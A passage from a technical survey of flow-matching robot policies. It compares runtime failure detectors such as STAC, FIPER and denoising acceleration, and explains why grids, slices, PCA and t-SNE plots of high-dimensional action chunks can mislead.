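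Episode length may also explain part of the detection rate. Successful π0.5 episodes on LIBERO lasted 15.5 chunks on average, while every failure ran to a limit of 28, 30 or 52 chunks, and a running total has more chances to cross the alarm level in a long episode. A timer set to the longest of 50 successful episodes would catch 53 per cent of these failures, with a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. Accel caught 85 per cent, so it probably adds information beyond episode length. The comparison did not include a timer, and testing one at the same false-alarm rate would show how much Accel adds.

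### Detectors that resample actions

An older method, based on resampling, is STAC, which Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* to catch erratic behaviour. Successive chunks of actions overlap when the robot executes only the first part of each chunk before generating the next. At each decision, STAC samples a batch of chunks and compares their distribution over the overlap with that from the previous decision. The two distributions are similar if the policy keeps going left or keeps both routes open, but differ if it switches from left to right. STAC adds up the differences over the episode and raises an alarm when the total exceeds that of 95 per cent of successful episodes.

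On a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box, STAC caught 99 per cent of failures and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of successes. On a real robot that pushes a chair, it caught 8 of 10 failures and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 successes. But STAC needs consecutive chunks to overlap. In the RoboCasa test with π0.5, they didn't, because the robot executed each chunk to the end before planning again. This explains STAC's 6 per cent detection rate in the table.

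Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) proposed FIPER in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. It predicts failure from unfamiliar observations and uncertainty about the action. To detect unfamiliar observations, FIPER trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on observations from successful episodes. The small network's errors tend to grow on unfamiliar observations. FIPER measures uncertainty about the action with action-chunk entropy (ACE), which it computes from a batch of sampled chunks. It adds up each score over a window of recent decisions and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high.

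ACE sorts the sampled gripper positions into bins and computes their entropy, which is low when the samples occupy few bins. Entropy penalizes a clear choice between two actions less than variance does. Suppose half the samples are at −1 and half at +1. Their variance is 1, and with ten bins their entropy is 0.69. If the samples are instead spread evenly from −1 to 1, which could mean that the policy has no clear plan, the variance falls to 0.33 but the entropy rises to 2.30. Entropy is correctly higher for the evenly spread samples, but a choice between two good actions still scores higher than a single good action, whose entropy is 0.

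On three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of failed and successful episodes it classified correctly, was 78 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for STAC. FIPER's alarms came on average 30 per cent of the way through the time limit, compared with 42 per cent for STAC's. FIPER detected 91 per cent of failures but also flagged 35 per cent of successes. With the same type of threshold, raising an alarm when either sign appeared detected every failure but flagged 95 per cent of successes, so requiring both signs prevents many false alarms. Each method's window length and threshold type were chosen using results on these same tasks, so all the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

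FIPER did less well in the comparison by Rao and colleagues, but they tested much larger models and used their own running total for every detector. FIPER's designers had advised against running totals. In the designers' tests, adding up scores over a whole episode could raise accuracy, but mainly because failed episodes last longer, and the alarms came much later.

In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) independently tested detectors on real robots and found similarly uneven results. They ran π0.5 and a smaller model, X-VLA, on six tasks and scored the detectors by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. With X-VLA, STAC scored 0.98 on a task with cups and 0.18 on one with a drawer. ACE scored 0.89 on both tasks with X-VLA, but only 0.41 and 0.31 with π0.5. Both methods were too slow to run live with 32 samples per decision, so the team evaluated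 them on recorded episodes.

Their own detector needs less computation. It measures the overlap between single successive chunks and how far the policy's internal features are from those in training. To keep random noise from affecting the feature measurement, it always evaluates the network at s = 0 with the same noise sample. On the cups and drawer tasks, it scored 0.93 and 0.91 with X-VLA, and 0.63 and 0.68 with π0.5. They did not test accel, for which Rao and colleagues report results only in simulation.

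### Harmless choice

A path can bend even when no possible action is wrong. For example, when the demonstrated actions follow a standard Gaussian, exact paths return to their starting points. With many small steps, each of these paths has an accel of 3.4, higher than the 3.0 for the path past the obstacle.

*Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by measuring the remaining spread at one late point on the path, s = 0.9. It estimates the spread from the field's divergence, the sum of the diagonal entries of its Jacobian, which the covariance identity converts into a variance. In the obstacle example, almost every sample has settled on one side by then, so its remaining spread is close to zero even though the policy uses both sides. Accel also includes the earlier part of the path, where most samples settle on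 a side.

They tested this with π0.5 on a LIBERO task in which a robot has to put two moka pots on a stove, in either order. The entropy of 20 sampled chunks was much higher than on other tasks, while the late spread was only slightly higher. They calculated this entropy from the samples' covariance, so the result doesn't apply directly to ACE's bins. They then used each measure to set how many actions the robot executed before planning again. The robot succeeded in 75 per cent of episodes with either measure, but it made 49 decisions per episode with the late spread and 58 with the entropy.

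Across all tasks, the two measures still agreed closely at s = 0.9, with a correlation of 0.88 between their scores for whole chunks. Estimating the divergence increased the time to generate a chunk from 68 to 204 milliseconds, while drawing the 20 samples increased it to 583.

### Missing knowledge

Ben-Ami and colleagues also moved objects progressively further from their trained positions. As π0.5's success rate fell from 99.6 to 10.2 per cent, the average spread rose at every flow time they measured. Unfamiliar scenes can therefore affect the field as Rao and colleagues describe, at least on average over many episodes. Using the spread to decide when to replan raised average success under these shifts only slightly, from 47.2 to 49.2 per cent.

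One network's velocity field can't fully separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, because both can leave several actions possible. To help separate them, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare the velocity fields of two or more networks trained on the same data. If the demonstrations contain both left and right turns, the networks should all learn similar fields with two basins despite the ambiguity. Where the data do not determine the action, their fields are more likely to differ.

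For two networks with velocities v₁ and v₂, the score averages

s/(1−s) · |v₁ − v₂|²

along a path that the first network generates, then repeats this with the roles reversed. The factor gives late differences more weight: 0.25 at s = 0.2 and 4 at s = 0.8. For exact fields, the integral of this quantity over all flow times is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

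An earlier version of the work, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested the score with SmolVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks. Higher disagreement correlated with lower success, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.71, compared with 0.31 for ACE. Two networks worked about as well as four. As a failure alarm, disagreement was 67 per cent accurate and caught 79 per cent of failures. The newer version reports overall accuracy 8 percentage points above existing methods, in tests that include real robots.

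One can plot the same comparison by integrating the same noise samples through both networks and overlaying the paths. Two basins that appear in the same places for both networks suggest a real choice in the data. If the basins move from one network to the other, they suggest missing knowledge instead. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

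### Imperfect fields and confident mistakes

Bending may also reflect poor training. Rao and colleagues describe their GR00T N1.7 model for LIBERO as severely undertrained, and accel caught only 53 per cent of its failures. They suspect that the model's velocity field is irregular everywhere, so that extra bending before a failure doesn't stand out. Solver error is another source of variation.

A straight path does not guarantee that the action is right. In one RoboCasa episode, the robot was told to turn off a burner but turned on a different one while accel stayed low. Rao and colleagues attribute the mistake to the large network that interprets the images and the instruction. The action expert then produced a clear action for the wrong goal, and resampling would probably have given the same action. Accel also missed failures in precise work, such as pressing a small microwave button, where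 an error too small to noticeably affect the path is enough to cause failure.

Unfamiliar scenes can produce straight paths too. The cup-grasping policy of He and colleagues replayed recorded motions even when a picture of a cat replaced one camera's view. If all noise leads to the same recorded motion, accel in the exact field is zero. Differences in training data may explain why Rao and colleagues plotted disordered fields instead. Their toy network learned from 4,096 actions for each of six observations, while the cup policy had one demonstration per cup position and may have retrieved the nearest one. Measuring accel on the cup policy would test this explanation.

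Resampling also misses many failures in which the policy acts consistently. In tests by Agia and colleagues, STAC caught only 44 per cent of such failures. They added a vision-language model that used video to assess whether the robot was making progress on its task. Together, the two detectors caught 93 per cent, but the false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher.

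## Why plots lose information as chunks grow

Plots of all but the smallest action chunks have to leave out some coordinates, whereas a score such as denoising acceleration can use all of them. Grids, slices and projections each fail differently.

### Chunk sizes

The table lists the chunk dimension D with and without the zero columns that many large models add as padding. The humanoid row comes from *HAF-VLA* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which adapted π0.5 to a walking robot. Each command to the robot has 14 numbers for the arms, 2 for the hands, 3 for walking, 2 for the head and 4 for the waist, plus 1 that selects a skill. The LIBERO row comes from *MambaAct* (Pham, Nguyen Le and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the action expert of π0.5 with a smaller network.

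| Policy | H | Real d | Real D | Padded D | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claw machine, one action | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | Pearce and colleagues |
| One arm, Can task | 4 | 7 | 28 | – | Patil and colleagues |
| Push-T | 16 | 2 | 32 | – | Chi and colleagues |
| π0.5, one arm on LIBERO | 10 | 7 | 70 | 320 | Pham and colleagues |
| π0.5, household robot | 50 | 18 or 19 | 900 or 950 | 1,600 | Black and colleagues |
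| HAF-VLA, humanoid | 100 | 26 | 2,600 | 3,200 | Gu and colleagues |

The padded figure for the household robot assumes the released model's 32 columns. D also varies between uses of the same model. With padding, π0.5 has 320 coordinates on LIBERO, 1,024 in *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), and 1,600 when Pham and colleagues run it on a real arm. Robots with jointed fingers need still more. The policy in *Human-as-Humanoid* (2026) outputs 60 joint values per command, which would make 3,000 coordinates before padding at a horizon of 50.

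### Padded coordinates

A padded coordinate is zero in every demonstration, so in the exact velocity field it moves straight to its final value, like any command that never varies. It doesn't affect the other coordinates, because it adds the same amount to the squared distance from every demonstration, and that amount cancels out of the softmax weights.

Padding affects measurements on the whole chunk. On LIBERO, 250 of the 320 coordinates are padding and correspond to no motor, yet they contribute about 78 per cent of the squared length of the starting noise. Since these coordinates move in straight lines, including them also makes every path look straighter. It is best to remove them before measuring lengths or choosing axes.

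Trained models handle the padding in different ways. Pham and colleagues add noise to it and train the network to remove that noise, while Gu and colleagues keep unused columns at zero throughout training. *Rho* (2026) leaves them out of the loss, so an arrow plotted in those columns means nothing. *Hi3R-VLA* (2026) resets them to zero after every integration step. If the padding contains noise, a trained network's output may depend on it even though the exact field would not, so a basin map should hold that noise fixed.

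### Grids

A grid with 20 points per axis needs 400 network evaluations in two dimensions, but 20³², or about 4 × 10⁴¹, for a Push-T chunk with D = 32. At a billion evaluations per second, that would take about 10²⁵ years. Even with only two points per axis, Push-T needs about 4 billion evaluations, and for D = 1,600 the number of evaluations has 482 digits.

Most of those evaluations would also be far from where noise samples fall. In 32 dimensions, a typical point on a grid with 20 values per dimension from −3 to 3 is about 10.3 from the origin, while a typical noise sample is about 5.7 away and rarely more than 7.5. Integrated paths avoid both problems.

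### Slices

A flat slice through the origin misses nearly all the starting noise, whose length is close to √D. *Experiments with Random Projection* (Dasgupta, 2013) explains why. Although a Gaussian is densest at its centre, in many dimensions there is far more volume further out. For Push-T, one such slice sets 30 of the 32 coordinates to zero. Only about one noise sample in 3 trillion has all 30 within 0.5 of zero, so near s = 0 the arrows on this slice are the network's extrapolations.

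For the exact field, a slice loses nothing if its plane passes through the origin and contains every demonstrated chunk for the observation. A sample's distance from the plane adds the same amount to its squared distance from each demonstration, so it cancels in the same way as the padding. Two demonstrated chunks and the origin always fit in one plane, so with two demonstrations the slice is correct even for D = 1,600. The slice goes wrong when other possible chunks lie outside the plane, or when a trained network gives odd outputs on inputs it has never seen.

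*Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) shows how to combine noise samples without changing their statistics. For standard Gaussian noise, this means dividing the weighted sum by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With D = 1,600, the plain average of two noise samples has a length of about 28, and the division restores it to 40, the typical length of a single sample.

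The correction removes one dimension from the plot, because it maps all points on a ray from the origin to the same noise vector. Two noise samples therefore give only a circle, like the one suggested earlier for basin maps. A two-dimensional map needs three samples, whose corrected combinations form a sphere that can be drawn flat, like a world map. This works only for the starting noise, because inputs later in flow time should also contain part of an action.

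### Projected arrows

A projection can use real samples, but it puts different chunks at the same point. Suppose the obstacle example has three commands per chunk, the demonstrators choose either (1, 1, 1) or (−1, −1, −1), and the plot shows only the first two commands. At s = 0.5, the half-denoised chunks (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.8) both appear at (0.2, 0.2). In the exact field, both visible components of the velocity are 1.57 for the first chunk, so its arrow points up and to the right, and −1.73 for the second, so its arrow points down and to the left. Both arrows are correct, so the plane has no single velocity field.

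The two projected paths also cross at that point at the same flow time, which would be an error in a complete plot but is normal in a projection.

If all the samples averaged at a point have the same flow time, the average arrow gives the exact field for a different policy, one that outputs only the two visible commands. At (0.2, 0.2), both components of this arrow are 0.93, so the plot shows movement up and to the right even though some samples move down and to the left. Following the averaged arrows would still produce the right distribution of visible commands, but along paths that no complete chunk takes. The projected field plots of Rao and colleagues also average over flow time, so they can't be interpreted this way.

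### A hidden mode

Suppose a policy with D = 1,600 has two equally common modes whose centres are 8 apart. Within each mode, chunks vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The modes hardly overlap along the line joining their centres, with only about 0.003 per cent of chunks on the wrong side of the midpoint.

Plotting the same chunks along a random direction shrinks the distance between the centres by a factor of about √1,600 = 40, so the typical gap is 0.2. Two equal Gaussians with a spread of 1 form two peaks only if their centres are more than 2 apart, so the plot shows one smooth hump. A random plane is barely better, with a typical gap of 0.28 and a chance of about 2 in 10²² that the gap exceeds 2.

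Trying many directions helps only a little. About one direction in 22 shows a gap above 0.4, but only about one in 7 × 10²² shows a gap above 2. *Linear Time Clustering for High Dimensional Mixtures of Gaussian Clouds* (Kushnir, Jalali and Saniee, 2017) sorts data into two groups by trying random directions until one separates them well enough, but in its illustration with 1,000 dimensions, the two centres are about 63 standard deviations apart.

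Plotting along a random direction can also make modes seem to separate later than they do. Suppose each mode is a single chunk, with the two chunks still 8 apart. The noisy samples form two peaks from s = 0.2 along the line joining the chunks, but only from s ≈ 0.91 along a typical random direction. A plot of ten denoising steps along that random direction would show one cloud up to s = 0.9, and the modes would seem to separate in the last step.

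### Why most projections look alike

Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. In *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, Dümbgen and Zerial (2011) found the exact conditions for a slightly broader result, in which the projections look like a mixture of round Gaussians that share a centre but may differ in width. As the dimension D grows, two independently drawn data points must be nearly perpendicular as seen from the centre, and the distribution of their distances from the centre, divided by √D, must converge. Dümbgen and Zerial warn against drawing hasty conclusions from a few projections.

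The hidden-mode example meets the first condition. The part of the inner product that comes from the modes is only 1 per cent of a typical squared length, so two chunks are almost perpendicular whether or not they share a mode. If the spread within each mode were 0.05 instead of 1, that part would be 80 per cent and the condition would fail. The typical gap along a random direction would still be 0.2, but this would be four times the spread, and the data would show two peaks in about 62 per cent of random directions. Visible separation depends on the gap relative to the spread, so finished actions that vary little within each mode can remain visibly separate in a random projection, even when D is 1,600.

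Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012), in *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, make the same exception for well-separated clusters. As an example of data that do lose their structure, they projected the 1,001 corners of a 1,000-dimensional simplex, all equally far apart, onto a random plane. The resulting plot is hard to distinguish from a plot of 1,001 Gaussian samples. In a random plane, a policy that only replays 1,001 very different recordings could therefore look like one that produces a continuous range of actions.

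Their general bound on the difference from a Gaussian is roughly proportional to one over the fourth root of D, so halving it takes 16 times as many coordinates. The bound guarantees very little for a Push-T chunk, although some cases, such as the simplex, approach a Gaussian much faster.

Averaged arrows become uninformative too. If the projected actions are roughly Gaussian with unit spread, the averaged exact field points straight towards the centre until s = 0.5 and straight away from it afterwards, whatever choices the full chunks contain. *On the conditional distributions of low-dimensional projections from high-dimensional data* (2013) proves a related result that, for most directions, the average of all complete data points at a given position along the direction is nearly linear in that position.

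### Axes chosen from the data

Better axes can reveal the hidden mode. In the example, the variance is 17 along the line between the centres and 1 in every other direction, so principal component analysis should find that line approximately from a few hundred sampled chunks. But if the chunks vary even more in two harmless ways, such as speed and timing, a plot of the first two components will show those instead. Dasgupta demonstrated this problem with five clusters in 100 dimensions, each with a spread up to 1,000 times larger in some directions than in others. Reducing the data to ten dimensions with principal component analysis virtually merged all five clusters, while a random projection to ten dimensions kept them about as separate as before.

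Choosing axes from the data can also make modes appear where there are none. If 100 samples of pure noise with D = 1,600 are coloured at random, half red and half blue, the red and blue averages will be about 8 apart. Plotted along the line between these averages, the samples form two groups, each with a spread of about 1, that look like the real modes above. Someone who coloured 100 chunks by whether the robot later succeeded, and then chose the axis in the same way, could get the same picture even if the chunk had no influence on success.

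Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, proved a more extreme version. When n data points have at least n − 1 coordinates each, any two-dimensional arrangement of the points appears in some plane, apart from degenerate cases. To demonstrate this, they found a plane in which 400 photographs of faces formed a pattern they had drawn beforehand. The problem fades gradually as the number of points grows. With 62 tissue samples and only ten measurements per sample, they still found a plane in which two groups looked noticeably separate.

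For pure Gaussian data, *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) describes limits on how far a one-dimensional projection can depart from a Gaussian, and notes that some misleading directions may be very hard to find. In the coloured example, however, a simple subtraction gives one.

A good check is to choose the axis from half the samples and plot only the other half. With 100 chunks for choosing the axis, the real modes would still be about 5.7 apart in the plotted half, while the random colours would overlap completely. Pires and Branco instead recommend repeating the whole analysis on artificial data with the same size, means and variances.

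Paths also need an artificial comparison, because principal components make even random motion look orderly. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied random walks with far more dimensions than steps. The k-th component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or 61 per cent for the first and 15 per cent for the second. Plotting one component against another gives a smooth Lissajous curve, the figure traced by two combined oscillations, and the first two components give a U shape.

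A diffusion policy that adds fresh noise for 100 steps takes a partly random walk through chunk space. A random walk can produce a smooth arc that captures three quarters of the variance, so such an arc is not evidence that denoising follows an organised route. The plot should include a simulated random walk with the same number and size of steps for comparison.

### What t-SNE distorts

t-SNE is a popular way to draw high-dimensional points without choosing a plane. For each point, it converts the distances to all others into neighbour probabilities, and adjusts the scale so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on the page so that their neighbour probabilities there are as similar as possible to the original ones. The axes have no meaning, and standard t-SNE gives positions only for the points supplied to it, so it offers no direct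 way to draw a velocity.

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) prove in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE can recover well-separated clusters. But separate clusters in a t-SNE plot are not good evidence that the data is well separated. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between chunks in the same mode and 65 between chunks in different modes, so chunks in different modes are about eight times as far apart as chunks in the same mode. If we add 3,200 to both squared distances, chunks in different modes are only 1 per cent farther apart than chunks in the same mode, but t-SNE can draw the same two clusters. This may help to find modes under high-dimensional noise, but the gap in the plot is not a reliable measure of the gap between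 actions.

t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them. They then added one point at the average of the data, and the two clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions, the average is closer to nearly every point than any other point is, so t-SNE tries to place everything near it. A plot of principal components still showed both clusters. Someone who adds a policy's average action to a t-SNE plot of sampled chunks, to see where it falls, may cause exactly this. A single cluster, as in the t-SNE plots of Pan and colleagues, is fairly good evidence against widely separated modes but weak evidence against modes with a small gap.

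t-SNE plots can also hide rare actions. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't draw one point extremely far from all the others, however far away it is in the data. In a set of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed 50 fraudulent ones in with the rest, while principal components kept most of them apart. Likewise, one extreme command among hundreds of ordinary ones could end up inside a cluster.

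Their early tests suggest that UMAP, a similar method, has some of the same faults. A better algorithm may not fix this, because *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that for many datasets no arrangement in a fixed number of dimensions keeps all neighbours close and all other points far apart.

### Longer horizons and more joints

Adding commands and adding joints both increase D, but they affect a plot differently. A joint can't jump between positions, so neighbouring commands are usually similar, and Pham and colleagues describe action sequences as strongly correlated. For example, if each command for a joint has a correlation of 0.95 with the next, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, the first two principal components of 50 commands for that joint keep about 72 per cent of the variance.

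If the robot sends commands twice as often over the same second of motion, D doubles but this share hardly changes. If it plans two seconds instead of one, the share falls to about 53 per cent. Adding joints lowers the share much more. With seven joints that vary independently and by equal amounts, two components keep only about 15 per cent, and with 26 they keep about 4 per cent. Real joints often move together, so the loss should usually be smaller.

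The correlation helps only with finished or nearly finished chunks. The starting noise is independent in every coordinate. For one joint over 50 commands, any plane therefore keeps only 4 per cent of the noise's variance, however smooth the final motion is. One could repeat a single row of noise for all 50 commands, as DSRL does with π0, which reduces the choice from 1,600 numbers to 32. But the rows were independent in training, so a map of repeated noise covers only a small and unusual part of the noise space. Patil and colleagues found worse golden tickets when they restricted their search to repeated noise.

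Complete grids become impractical beyond about three dimensions, but the usefulness of a projection depends more on the number of possible actions and how far apart they are. No single value of D therefore marks where plots stop being useful. In the exact field, N demonstrated chunks need at most N − 1 directions, because the components perpendicular to those directions move in a straight line. A humanoid observation with two clearly different actions can thus be easier to plot than a Push-T observation with 30, even though the humanoid has 2,600 coordinates and Push-T has 32.

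## Projections and policy designs for longer chunks

When a chunk has too many coordinates to plot, one can project it onto a plane or build a policy whose velocity field has fewer coordinates. Principal component analysis is a common way to choose the plane.

### A principal-component plot of denoising

*Flowing With Purpose* uses such a plot to compare ordinary flow matching with LAFM on LIBERO-90, a suite of 90 simulated tasks. LAFM first predicts what kind of movement comes next, then draws its starting noise from a Gaussian learned for that kind of movement. Both policies denoised the same 512 randomly chosen items in ten steps. The plot's axes are the first two principal components of the demonstrated chunks. Lines join the noise to the finished actions, and LAFM's lines are shorter and less tangled.

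The 512 items come from many observations, so neighbouring lines generally follow different velocity fields. Two groups of endpoints may come from two tasks that each have only one valid action. The plot therefore can't show whether either policy has several modes at one observation, or where the borders between basins lie.

Shifting the noise sideways also distorts horizontal motion in the plot. An offset that starts at c and shrinks in proportion to 1 − s adds a constant rightward velocity of c to every path. In the obstacle example, the five-step path from 0.5 moves left and then turns back. With an offset of 5, its plotted velocities would rise from 4.50 to 7.02, and the path would appear to move right throughout. Horizontal lengths and turning points in the plot are therefore unreliable, but vertical positions are unaffected.

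The figure also gives the share of variance that each axis explains, but this share describes the demonstrated actions, not the denoising. Suppose a chunk has 70 coordinates, the actions and the noise each have a variance of 1 in every coordinate, and the plane keeps 70 per cent of the actions' variance, or 49 units. The plane keeps only 2 of the 70 units of noise variance. It therefore keeps (49 + 2)/140, or 36 per cent, of the variance in the training velocities a − z.

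LAFM's lines are shorter partly because of its design. In this example, standard noise adds 70 to the average squared distance between noise and action, while noise half as wide adds 17.5. LAFM succeeded in 93.0 per cent of trials, against 82.6 for the other policy. But both policies did about equally well with a single denoising step, so integration errors along tangled paths can't explain the gap.

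### How many dimensions real chunks occupy

*UniVEP* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how widely real chunks, Gaussian noise and the training velocities each spread through their space. The real chunks came from 50 two-armed RoboTwin tasks, with 40 chunks per task. Each chunk had 32 commands of 14 numbers, so D was 448.

One measure of dimension is the participation ratio, 1/Σp², where each p is the share of variance in one principal component. It equals k when k components share the variance equally. Another measure, TwoNN, estimates the dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. The table gives averages over the tasks.

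| Measure | Demonstrated chunks | Training velocities | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2.47 | 10.84 | 35.81 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 4.32 | 29.66 | 33.00 |
| Components for 99% of variance | 11.56 | 38.04 | 39.00 |
| TwoNN | 2.63 | 41.37 | 80.27 |

The values in the last two columns are far below the true dimension because 40 points can vary in at most 39 directions. Forty samples of 448-dimensional Gaussian noise should give a participation ratio of about 36, as they did here. The demonstrated chunks are well below that value, so they really are concentrated in a few directions.

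A two-dimensional plot may not be enough for a task with a participation ratio of exactly 2.47, because the first two components hold at most 90 per cent of its variance. The remaining directions may also matter more to the task than their variance suggests, since a correction of a few millimetres can decide whether a part fits into a hole. The 40 chunks come from one task rather than one observation, so these figures don't measure how many directions separate the valid actions at a given moment.

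Actions for robots with many joints vary mostly along a few dimensions. *ACiT* (2026) found participation ratios between 1.44 and 4.42 for single commands to 14 joints on four two-armed tasks. In *Robotic Assistant* (2025), four principal components accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in 16 hand joints. In the same work, absolute hand positions had an irregular distribution, while the changes from one moment to the next were close to Gaussian. A plot of one representation may therefore show groups that a plot of the other doesn't.

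Liang and colleagues asked whether a network should output the velocity or the finished action chunk. If it predicts the chunk, the posterior-mean formula gives the velocity. The two outputs are mathematically equivalent, but trained networks make different errors. At s = 0, the ideal prediction is the average demonstrated chunk for the given observation, whatever the noise. When they changed only the noise, the variance of the predicted chunk was 2.6 to 121 times as large in networks trained on velocity as in networks trained on finished chunks.

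Near the end of denoising, the velocity networks did better than networks trained directly on finished chunks, which at s = 0.99 made the nearly clean input worse in all six settings. For the model StarVLA in its standard test scenes, the typical error was about 0.30 per coordinate. Converting the prediction to a velocity divides this error by 0.01, which raises it to about 30, so late arrows from such a network are mostly error.

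UniVEP trains one network to predict both the finished chunk and the velocity. The policy uses the chunk prediction up to s = 0.5 and the velocity prediction after that. On RoboTwin, UniVEP's StarVLA version succeeded 61.36 per cent of the time with one evaluation, compared with 59.96 per cent for the best single-output version with 16 evaluations. With one evaluation the policy never switches to velocities, so this gain must come from the joint training. A plot of the field should switch predictions at the same point as the policy, and its arrows may change abruptly there.

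### Nearly flat paths in image models

A path can be nearly flat even if the endpoints of different paths are spread over many dimensions. The measurements come from image models, not robots. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Regularity in Deterministic Sampling of Diffusion-based Generative Models*, generated 5,000 paths with 100 Euler steps each. For 64 × 64 pixel images, the paths strayed at most about 30 units from the straight line between their endpoints, over a distance of 8,800. The straight line and two principal components of the remaining movement together explained about 85 per cent of the variance. An earlier version, *On the Trajectory Regularity of ODE-based Diffusion Sampling* (2024), had already reported that the paths share a common shape.

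Much of this straightness comes from the scale of the noise. These models start with noise 80 times as wide as a standard Gaussian. In 12,288 coordinates, a typical noise vector is about 8,870 units long, which is nearly the whole distance. The largest deviation occurs at a noise level of about 10, or s ≈ 0.09 in flow matching. In flow-matching coordinates, this deviation is about 2 per cent of the distance instead of 0.3 per cent.

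*Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (2026) reports that three principal components retain 99.93 per cent of the denoising trajectory on a set of text-to-image tests. A perfectly straight path needs only one component, which makes the high figure less surprising.

Even if each path is flat, a single plane may not suit all of them. *Diffusion Sampling Correction via Approximately 10 Parameters* (2024) found that three components are enough for one path, but that different samples' paths lie in different three-dimensional subspaces. *LEAP* (2026) derives the same result mathematically, with a subspace that depends on each path's starting noise. Chen and colleagues rotated the paths to align them before plotting 30 together, so their figure shows that the paths have similar shapes, but not that they pass through the same places. The figure also stretches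 the two sideways axes by orders of magnitude, which makes slight bends look large.

In the simplest robot case, with two demonstrated chunks, the exact velocity field bends a path only along the line joining the chunks, so the path lies in a plane for any D. The plane also contains a direction set by the sample's noise, so two samples usually have different planes. All these planes share only the direction of the line between the two chunks, which is also the direction that matters for choosing between them.

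### Planes chosen for a question

If two modes are known, the line joining their average chunks is a better axis than a principal component. The coordinate of a partly denoised chunk along this axis is its dot product with the difference between the two averages, divided by the length of that difference. One can plot this coordinate against flow time, as for a policy with D = 1. For two demonstrated chunks and the exact field, the plot keeps all the information that affects which chunk the path reaches.

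In the earlier example with demonstrations at (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), a plot of only the first two commands puts the half-denoised chunks (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.8) at the same point. Projecting them onto the line joining the two demonstrations separates them. They are then at 0.69 and −0.23, with velocities of 2.02 and −1.84 along the line, so each moves towards the mode in which it will end.

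A slice that moves with one of the sampled paths can show the field between them. At each flow time, the slice keeps all the perpendicular coordinates at their values on that path and varies only the position along the joining line. The network then receives inputs with a realistic amount of noise, unlike in a slice that sets the hidden coordinates to zero. The measurement of how strongly a network responds to the noisy chunk varies the network's input along the same line.

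The axes can also be chosen to suit a particular question. If the commands are displacements, the sum of the first ten sideways commands is how far the gripper has moved sideways after ten steps, so it can serve as an axis with a physical meaning. To check whether a generated chunk copies a recording, one can use the plane through that chunk and the two nearest recordings. Three points always fit in a plane, so the plot shows all three distances between them correctly.

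### Checks for a projected plot

The same plane can keep most of the variance in the finished chunks but almost none in the noise or the velocities, so the share kept should be reported separately for each.

A large hidden velocity does not by itself make a plot misleading. With two chunks 8 apart and D = 1,600, more than 99.9 per cent of the squared velocity at s = 0 is perpendicular to the joining line. Nearly all of that perpendicular part removes noise in a straight line, and the plot along the joining line is still exact. A better test is to compare the visible arrows of samples at the same flow time and nearly the same visible position. If the arrows differ, as in the two-command plot above, hidden coordinates are affecting the visible movement.

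Plotting the predicted finished chunk, x + (1−s)·v, alongside the arrows also helps, because it removes the noise that the network predicts correctly. Any hidden variation that remains is in the action itself. Plotting the same samples on a second plane, such as the third and fourth components, can reveal a split that the first plane hides.

New noise samples can replace the held-out half in the earlier check on axes chosen from the data. The observation, the axes and the definition of the modes should stay the same.

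The strongest check of a plot is to shift the starting noise and see whether the action changes as the plot predicts. If the plot shows a border between left and right at the middle of the joining line, one can shift each starting noise by one unit towards the right-hand mode, integrate again, and count how many chunks switch from left to right. With two equally common chunks and the exact field, 34 per cent of all samples should switch, because that share starts within one unit to the left of the border. The earlier figure for a random shift of the same length was only about 0.8 per cent at D = 1,600.

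If the two shifts have the same effect, the plotted axis has no special role. If neither has an effect, the network may have lost a mode or may barely respond to the noise. Running a few of the altered chunks on the robot would show whether the plotted difference matters to the task.

### A velocity field over single actions

*Streaming Flow Policy* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for most projections by defining the velocity field over a single action of d numbers. Flow time is the same as execution time, so each integration step produces the next command, which the robot can execute immediately. On Push-T, the field has 2 coordinates instead of 32, so one can plot the whole field at any given time.

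Training treats a demonstrated chunk as a curve ξ(t), with t running from 0 at the start of the chunk to 1 at its end. For an action a near the curve, the target velocity is

v = ξ′(t) − k(a − ξ(t))

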